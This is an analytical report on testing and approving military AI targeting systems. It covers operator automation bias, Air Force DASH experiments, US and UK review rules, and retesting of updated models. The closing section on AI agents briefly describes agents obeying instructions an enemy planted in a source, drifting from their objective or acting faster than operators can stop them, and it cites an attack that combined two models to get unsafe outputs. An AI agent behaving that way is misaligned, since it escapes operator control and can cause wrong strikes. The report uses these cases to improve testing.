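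A radar test would not have exposed the Vincennes crew's error. Testers could look for errors like it by freezing the displays during an exercise, asking each crew member whether a tracked aircraft is climbing or descending, and comparing the answers with the system's log.

### What to measure

Testers first need to know how well the crew does without the software. They should then give the crew a mix of correct and deliberately wrong recommendations and report the acceptance rate for each. Both rates matter because an operator who rejected everything would catch every planted error but also reject every correct recommendation.

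The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones and be about as rare, because operators who see one wrong recommendation in five will probably stay more alert than operators who see one in a hundred. But rare errors require long tests. To plant 20 errors at a rate of one in a hundred, testers need 2,000 recommendations, or 40 hours of work for a crew that handles 50 an hour. Even 20 errors give only a rough estimate of how often the crew accepts wrong recommendations. If it accepts two of them, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 32%.

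The time operators spend checking helps explain the acceptance rates. The software can log when a recommendation appears, which images the operator opens and when the operator decides. An operator who approves a recommendation within two seconds without opening the image hasn't checked it. A forty-second delay might be due to careful study or a slow screen, so testers need to see what the operator did in that time.

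Testers can measure workload with questionnaires, or by giving operators a second task, such as answering radio calls, and seeing when they start to miss calls. Raising the pace in stages is even more useful. For example, a commander who learns that a crew accepts 10% of wrong recommendations at 20 targets an hour, and 50% at 100 an hour, knows roughly what pace to set.

Finally, testers should check whether the crew can stop an attack. After the commander approves a strike on the launcher, the testers might drive a bus full of dummies alongside it. The missile flies for 60 seconds. If the analyst takes 15 seconds to notice the bus, 20 to reach the commander and 10 to explain, and the order to divert takes another 10 to reach the missile, the missile has five seconds left to turn away. Officers with real authority to approve strikes should take part, since a junior officer playing the commander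 may decide faster than the real one would.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple task, identifying whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice supposedly from a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

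Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it.

The switching rate is only a rough measure of over-reliance, though, because changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. Participants also averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested.

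In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. This time they scored responses to right and wrong advice separately. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Using a statistical model that adjusts for differences in practice scores and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

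The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519. The researchers analysed 516, so they appear to have included rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and to have counted cadets who kept a correct answer as rejecting correct advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

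The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of justified confidence. It might be in a real headquarters, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Operators who respond to claims about testing can be misled by exaggerated ones.

The study is, by its own account, the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and it gives some reason to think that training helps. But the cadets were students filling in a 12-minute survey, the members of the public they were compared with had answered three years earlier, and the design could not detect errors of omission. An analyst ten hours into a night shift might do much worse than the cadets did.

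### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run more realistic trials with serving personnel. In 2025 it held three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. Each time, software teams, mostly from industry, had about two weeks to build AI tools for air battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The main public accounts come from the military itself. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the first experiment, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War) covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) covers the third.

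| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable against a target | Match weapons to identified targets | Produce full courses of action |
| Speed | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
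| Quality | Machine errors on par with human errors | Accuracy on par with people | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's |

The speed figures depend heavily on what people count. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that in DASH 2 staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is 400 times as many plans per second. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at 16-fold.

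Somebody has to read the plans that the AI produces. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each plan would need 50 minutes per problem. Claude added that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Their faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and an officer skimming 300 plans could easily miss them.

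The gap between 97% and 48% in DASH 3 is less decisive than it looks because the test conditions favoured the software. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given operators problems outside their normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked under time pressure with about 20 pages of new material and unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. The company behind the best tool had in advance cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. Its 97% is also the best result from several tools, so luck may have helped. Ohlund said none of the industry tools was ready for operational use.

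In DASH 1, the battle managers worked unaided first and then used the tools on similar scenarios, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The organisers could have checked for this by having half the crews start with the tools.

The Air Force has apparently published no figures on how often operators in these experiments accepted a wrong recommendation, how long they spent checking, or whether they could stop an attack in time. Its researchers collected workload data in DASH 2, but the official account gives no results. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said that some of the AI's answers were "about 80% solutions" and that her trust grew as she used it. Her growing trust could be calibrated reliance or the beginning of automation bias, and only a test with planted errors would show which. DASH 2 also started from targets somebody had already identified, so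 it did not test whether anyone would notice a misidentified one.

A separate Air Force experiment in June 2025 had a more promising design. According to AFCEA's *Air Force Experiments With AI To Advance the Kill Chain*, targeting teams developed courses of action without relying on the AI, and observers compared these with Maven's recommendations. The article gives no scores.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three DASH tasks in an experiment called MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) reports that, according to one captain, a task that had taken his team up to an hour a week earlier now took so little time that they could finish five or six. By then his team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but early trends showed much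 faster decisions.

### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco reports that the Army hopes to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which is even more demanding. One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, about half the shortest time Horowitz and Kahn allowed for looking at one aircraft and comparing a few features. That leaves no time to open a second image or telephone anyone.

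A team would have longer. The number of people needed is

people = decisions per hour × reviewers per decision × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

If a proper check takes five minutes, assigning one reviewer to each decision requires 84 people working without a break, and assigning two requires 167. A cell of 20 with two reviewers per decision would have 36 seconds for each review. But if one commander must approve every decision, the commander has 3.6 seconds for each, no matter how many analysts help.

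Many of the 1,000 decisions would be dismissals, which can be quick. If one person dismisses 900 candidates at two seconds each, that takes half the hour and leaves 18 seconds for each of the other 100. At that speed, the person could also easily dismiss a real launcher by mistake, so testers should plant real targets among the candidates that look worthless.

Approving targets in batches doesn't by itself allow more time for each one, since ten targets in 36 seconds still leaves 3.6 seconds per target. Batching helps when the targets share most of their evidence, such as ten trucks in one convoy. But if staff have misidentified the convoy, one approval produces ten wrong strikes.

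Commanders can also do most of their thinking beforehand. A commander might spend an hour deciding that units may attack any launcher in a valley until noon. Someone then only has to check whether each vehicle fits the description and whether anything has changed, such as refugees entering the valley. If an autonomous weapon makes that check, testers need to examine the commander's rule as well as the recogniser.

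People may be unable to approve each engagement when defending against swarms of drones. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the American company Epirus, wants people to begin "in the loop" and eventually only start the loop. People would then mainly decide when to switch the system on and when to stop it, so a test would need to concentrate on those decisions.

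### Approval and control

On 16 September 2026, less than seven months after the school strike in Minab, the congressional Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of "meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" as a concern. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

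Supporters argue that these tools give people more room for judgment. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, said that the more AI the military used in decision-making, the more time people would have for "the human aspects of warfare". Elizabeth Frost, the Air Force researcher who led a later DASH experiment, says in Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental capacity.

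Both arguments could be right, depending on what commanders do with the time. Suppose a tool cuts the work of planning a strike from 19 minutes to two. If the number of strikes stays the same, the staff gain 17 minutes per strike to look for civilians or question the identification, but if commanders ask for nine times as many strikes, the staff gain almost no time. The captain at MASH described the benefit as more tasks completed, which suggests that at least some of the saved time will go to more strikes.

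American policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a trial can provide some evidence of whether approvers are exercising it. Testers could mix 100 wrong recommendations in with right ones and send them to approvers working at the planned wartime pace. If the approvers stop 80 of the wrong ones, the approval step is a real safeguard, but if they stop only five, it provides very little protection, and the commander should slow the pace or add reviewers before relying on it.

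## Approval before fielding and the independence of testers

Before troops can use a system, someone has to decide whether its test results are good enough. For autonomous weapons in the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for that decision. The directive revised a 2012 policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it did not radically change that policy and considered it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of these weapons.

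### What the directive requires

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, however the Pentagon buys them. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within the area and time the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request operator input. For a drone that finds and attacks launchers in a valley, testers might jam its navigation near the valley's edge and check whether it turns back. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

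The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Wording like this is hard to avoid, because any weapon that can fire carries some risk. But one group of officials could accept 99% reliability while another insisted on 99.9%, which takes about ten times as many trials to show.

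The standard for human control is just as open-ended. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use a weapon, but the directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who studies the valley for an hour and then sends in the drone until noon may well meet the standard. The weapon's displays must make its status clear, and the armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise this judgment, but officials don't have to ask how many planted errors the operators caught.

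### Senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice, from three senior officials each time. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and the plans. They check, for instance, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials examine test results, training and the final legal review, and confirm that somebody will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

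Three officials must approve a weapon before fielding, including the one in charge of buying weapons. The operational test office has no vote, but it has a representative on the working group that supports the review. It influences the decision mainly through evidence, because it approves test plans and evaluates results for weapons on its oversight list. If a weapon isn't on the list, the service that wants it largely oversees its own tests.

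Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though not from the directive's testing rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets, not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
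- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The missile in the launcher example is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. A drone that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes generally needs one. The exemption for defending bases would probably cover Patriot in its automatic mode. This exemption is reasonable because incoming missiles leave little time for decisions and an operator can still intervene. But Patriot crews were supervising their batteries in 2003 when they shot down two friendly aircraft.

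When the military need is urgent, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules, so engineers should still test the weapon, but the three officials no longer have to check the results. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a law reproduced in AGORA, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress why it issued any waiver, what the waiver covers and how long it should last. The Pentagon has 30 days to do so, during which US forces would strike about 10,000 targets at the average pace of Operation Epic Fury.

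Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

### Targeting software outside the review

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". On the usual reading, this leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven, although they can greatly influence what a force attacks. Suppose the software detects 200 vehicles and shows 20 to the staff, who approve strikes on ten. The staff chose all ten targets, but only from the 20 vehicles the software showed them.

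The same algorithm can fall under different rules depending on where engineers install it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify potential targets, point them out to operators and rank them, so a recogniser built into an armed drone has to go through the directive's tests. If the recogniser instead runs on a command platform that sends coordinates to the same drone, the directive arguably no longer applies to it. This reading is open to dispute because the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system, but the directive doesn't specify which equipment counts as related.

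CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but officials would have to decide where the chain ends. If it included every weather feed and fuel database, almost any software update could trigger a senior review. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates, ranks or locates targets, since a fault there can directly change what a force hits.

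The directive requires AI in weapons to be robust and quick to reprogram, but it leaves detailed test methods to other guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore slightly too harsh in reporting that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement for the 2023 version. It may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting manual in April.

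NSPM-11 gives only a rough idea of what might change. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't mention human judgment. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which could supply some of the detail the directive lacks.

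One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers, because a supplier could no longer quietly replace the version they had approved. It would also prevent the supplier from switching off a system it considered unsafe.

According to NDTV, the April targeting manual says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

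In a letter dated 12 June, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by recommendations from decision-support systems (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also raised the possibility that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping the ally would then restrict American bases. Ordinary accident statistics would be of little use in estimating that risk.

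### The Senate's proposal

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the senior review into the annual defence bill, which would make it a law the Pentagon couldn't rewrite. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more concrete requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses.

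Those records would help with testing as well as investigations. If a drone attacked a fuel tanker, engineers could see whether the recogniser had misread the image or the fused position had been wrong. The proposal covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so parts of it might apply to decision-support systems. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the proposal is hardly an attempt to stop it. The House version would only tell the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues.

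The proposal isn't law, and its prospects are uncertain for reasons that have little to do with AI. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight considered a final bill likely but expected no vote before December.

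If Congress doesn't pass a bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and Democratic committee leaders will start again. That might only delay the proposal, because Jack Reed, one of the two senators behind the original text, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Senate's text would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions. The office has far fewer people than it did when the Pentagon wrote the 2023 directive. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shed staff, and GAO counted the authorised civilian posts before and after:

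| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors. On these figures, each civilian post covered about three programmes before the cuts and just under four in January 2026. This increase understates the loss, because the office kept the ratio down partly by dropping programmes. With the old list, each post would now cover nearly six. Cyber has recovered almost all its posts, while land warfare has lost about three-quarters.

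The Pentagon said that some of the office's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required, and that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year. These reasons have some merit, since the services have their own test agencies and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the Pentagon had given no analysis to support the cuts as of May, according to an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) and other members of Congress. The letter gives a figure of 126 posts before the cuts, which doesn't match GAO's table.

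Staff told GAO they now had more programmes to oversee, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They thought this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The order also ended support from contractors who managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and staff lost access to those data for about two months. The same office wrote Manual 5000.101, and about half as many people must now fit the promised update on generative AI around their other work.

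Staff also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts. The other 95 or so may still have been tested, but outsiders depend mainly on assurances from the service that wanted the system.

Publication is another safeguard. Congress created the office in 1983 to report directly to the defence secretary and to Congress, and outsiders could read its findings in public annual reports. According to the Warren letter, the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026. Congress had also passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, but Liang reports that this year's request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

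Some testing may also move closer to the people who want the weapons. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Senate's version of such a command would have its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers who work with drone units every day would probably notice practical problems sooner, but they would also answer to a commander whose success depends on fielding drones quickly.

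MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the leaders of the effort as promising that nobody will declare a system ready on paper, and that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems expand. Combat is realistic, but it is a poor way to measure errors because the ground truth is often unavailable and a wrong strike counts against the system only after it has killed somebody.

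### The cost of waiting

Waiting for tests can also kill people, because the longer a base has no working defence against drones, the more likely an attack is to get through. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Under the memo, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need, and a service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk.

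Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two lives a month, so a three-month test would cost six. Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the gun mistakes friendly helicopters for drones, that this fault would kill 40 people before anyone corrected it, and that the test would catch it nine times out of ten. On average the test saves

0.2 × 0.9 × 40 = 7.2 lives

and is worth the wait. If the chance of the fault is only one in ten, the test saves 3.6 lives and costs six. Commanders can't know that chance precisely, and earlier tests are the best way to estimate it.

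The memo also allows interim approval for limited use of the gun when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. For example, a commander could use it only when no friendly aircraft are flying, while testing continues.

The argument is strongest for defensive weapons that troops urgently need. It is harder to apply to software that recommends targets, because a month's delay may mean fewer strikes but not necessarily more deaths on either side. Cutting the number of people who oversee tests also won't remove every delay, such as those caused by negotiations over contractors' data and models.

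### Article 36 and JSP 936

A weapon can work as designed and still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe tests or require states to publish their findings. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

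Lawyers reviewing an ordinary bomb can learn much of what they need from its design and expected use. Reviewing an autonomous weapon takes more evidence, because the weapon's ability to distinguish a launcher from a civilian fuel tanker depends on its error rates where troops will use it. A lawyer who knew the recogniser's recall but not its false-alarm rate couldn't judge that ability.

Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software counts as a "means or method of warfare". If it does, an Article 36 review could cover the software as well as the missile. American practice seems to be moving away from such broad reviews, at least for defence against drones, because the September memo says that passive sensors and other systems that aren't weapons will not face extensive legal review. A sensor that mistakes a helicopter for a drone could still cause a gun to shoot down the helicopter.

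Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules for dependable AI, has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. It applies to AI throughout British defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon, so it would cover a British equivalent of Maven. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people. It doesn't replace the Article 36 review. The rules are a policy, so ministers could change them without Parliament's approval, much as the Pentagon can change its directive.

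Neither country's rules clearly require anyone to approve a whole chain. American reviewers normally examine one weapon, and British reviewers examine a weapon or an AI project. In the launcher example, the recogniser, the fusion software and the missile could each pass a review even if the drone's clock ran five seconds fast. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to covering the chain because it requires a weapon's data inputs to be monitored. Reviewers could use that requirement to ask who maintains the target database and how old its entries are.

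The combatant commander, who runs operations in a region, has authority over much of the assembled chain. The directive requires the commander to use each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. Nobody has to certify beforehand that the weapons, sensors and software work together.

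## Retesting systems that change after approval

An approval rests on tests of one version of a system, in the conditions and with the connections it had at the time. Evidence about the launcher recogniser could go out of date if the developers release a new model, the satellite company changes how it processes images, or the enemy switches to a new kind of netting. It could also go out of date if someone connects the recogniser to a drone whose camera it wasn't tested with, or if an AI agent that works with the recogniser acts on an error saved in its memory a week earlier.

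Of these changes, only the new model is sure to bring a new version number, which normally prompts a retest. After any of the others, the system's error rate can double while the paperwork still lists it as approved and unchanged.

### Fixed, updated and learning systems

A fixed model keeps the same parameters after approval, so it should produce the same output for a given image in June as it did in January. But enemy launchers may look different by June, so testers still have to watch for changes in the enemy, the weather and the data.

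A model that is updated periodically changes on known dates. For example, the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly adjusted its algorithms every 90 days. Each release is in effect a new model, but testers can examine it before troops use it.

A model that learns in service changes while troops are using it. Suppose a drone's recogniser retrains every night on the vehicles that analysts confirmed as launchers. One day it marks 100 vehicles as launchers, of which 90 are, and the analysts confirm all 90 and six of the ten mistakes. The recogniser then trains on 96 images, six of them wrongly labelled. It learns nothing from the launchers it missed, because nobody confirmed them. An enemy could also add wrong labels by parking decoys where the drone will see them. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification at a single point in time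 loses much of its meaning for such weapons. It also describes drones that reportedly attacked in Ukraine in 2026 without a link to an operator, but notes that their AI was not adapting to battlefield data.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by letting a separate copy of the model learn and releasing that copy only after testing it. The model on the drone would then be updated periodically, so the drone would adapt more slowly, which matters if the enemy changes its netting every week.

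### A retest, step by step

If developers retrain the launcher recogniser on 50,000 new images, testers begin with an impact analysis to determine what the change could affect and which earlier evidence still holds. The new version may give higher confidence scores, which the fusion software uses to select the vehicles it displays, so the testers need to repeat the recognition, fusion and crew tests. They can probably keep the results of the missile's live firings, since the missile receives the same kind of order as before.

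Next come regression tests, which check whether the update has damaged anything that used to work. An average can hide such damage:

| Target type | Images | Old version found | New version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 700 | 595 (85%) | 651 (93%) |
| Artillery | 200 | 160 (80%) | 176 (88%) |
| Missile launchers | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| All targets | 1,000 | 845 (84.5%) | 897 (89.7%) |

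The new version's overall detection rate is five percentage points higher, but it misses three times as many launchers, so a commander hunting launchers should keep the old version.

Testers can check whether the fall is due to chance by running both versions on the same images. Suppose the new version misses 24 launchers that the old one found, and finds four that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good at finding launchers, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 tests. With only ten launchers in the set, a fall from nine to seven would be almost no evidence of a real decline. False alarms also become more likely when testers compare many types. If they compare 20 types and each has a one-in-20 chance of showing a false fall, a harmless update has a 64% chance of appearing to worsen detection of at least one type. A sensible response is to retest any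 suspect type on new images.

Each updated version should be compared with a fixed baseline, usually the version that officials originally approved. If the rule instead allowed recall to fall by up to two points from the previous version, ten updates that each lowered launcher recall by one point would all pass, and recall would drop from 90% to 80%. Testers also need new images alongside the old ones, because a system that detects launchers under last year's camouflage netting may miss them under newer netting.

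If the new version passes, it can go to one headquarters first. It might run in the background at first, so that testers see its marks while analysts continue to use the old version. This exposes it to current data without affecting any strikes. The background run doesn't show how analysts will react to the new marks, so a few crews should then use the new version under supervision.

Monitoring continues after the wider release, but missed launchers are hard to count. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the recogniser missed 10 of 100 launchers, so analysts would have to check about 940 unmarked vehicles to find one missed launcher. If recall fell to 70%, they would have to check about 315. It takes less work to park a few mock launchers at known positions each week and see whether the recogniser marks them.

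### Withdrawing an approval

Someone should decide before the release what would lead to withdrawing the new version. For example, the force might go back to the old version if the new one detects fewer than 40 of 50 mock launchers. Engineers also need to test switching back, since the old version may not work with a database whose format has since changed.

An approval can also expire on a set date, or when a named event occurs, such as the addition of a new sensor to the network. Whoever wants to keep using the system then has to justify renewing the approval. But an approval that expires during a battle could deprive troops of a tool that still works, and officials who expect this may extend every approval automatically. A compromise would be to restrict the system when its approval lapses. For instance, the recogniser could keep suggesting places for a drone to look, but staff would stop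 using its marks to support an identification.

Pentagon programmes get little help in setting such rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traces an imaginary AI programme through the planning stage of the department's main route for buying software. It finds that guidance is weak or missing on when to retrain a model, how to trace its versions and how to manage declining performance. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but programme offices have to find and interpret them on their own.

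### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses some of its own sources and tools. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether established test methods work for agents. In a study published in August, they collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then worked out what the practices take for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them. The examples here apply their list to an agent that searches for launchers:

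| Testers usually assume that | But the agent might |
|---|---|
| They can sort its possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Combine permitted actions in a way nobody foresaw |
| They know what inputs it will receive | Read an untested source and obey an instruction the enemy planted there |
| Its connections stay the same | Start using a new database or hand work to a new agent |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Take a different path each time, because each step depends on the last |
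| Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Carry over guesses from earlier sessions |
| Its objective stays the same | Drift from finding launchers to finding any military lorry |
| Tested parts remain predictable when combined | Pass a guess to another agent, which treats it as a fact |
| An operator can understand and stop it | Finish fifty steps before anyone has read the first |

Changes in an agent's memory are probably the easiest to overlook, because the software stays the same and nothing prompts a retest. Suppose the agent sees launchers leave a tunnel before dawn three days running and stores a note that vehicles leaving at that hour are launchers. A week later, a fuel convoy leaves at the same time and the agent nominates it as a target. The incoming shift can't distinguish the stored guess from a sensor observation. Clearing the memory every night would prevent this error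 but would also remove useful knowledge of the launchers' habits. Even if an analyst deletes the note, its conclusion may survive in summaries the agent has already sent to other agents.

Testing each agent separately doesn't establish that they are safe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe outputs from two language models less than 3% of the time when they attacked each one alone, but 43% of the time when they used the two together. The attackers chose the combination deliberately, so the 43% is not an estimate for a military network, but the experiment shows that two models can each test well alone and still produce unsafe outputs when used together.

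### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim, such as that an agent is reliable at command and control. They set out ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support if the methods mature. Four kinds of claim seem most useful for the launcher agent:

- **A bounded mission.** The agent is fit to suggest where drones should look for launchers in one valley, using listed sources. The evidence doesn't extend to recommending strikes or to the next valley.
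- **A sound path to the answer.** Testers check the agent's sources, tools and intermediate steps as well as its final answer. An agent that names the right truck after reading the wrong database has been lucky.
- **Enforced rules.** Separate software blocks forbidden actions, such as sending coordinates to a weapon without a recorded approval. Engineers can sometimes prove that the blocking software follows the rule, though not that the approval was wise.
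- **Known variation.** Testers run the same scenario many times from the same starting memory and measure how much the results differ.

Detecting a change in performance takes many runs. If the agent finds the launcher in 16 of 20 runs at approval and 12 of 20 a month later, the difference could easily be chance. If it goes from 160 of 200 to 120 of 200, its performance has almost certainly changed.

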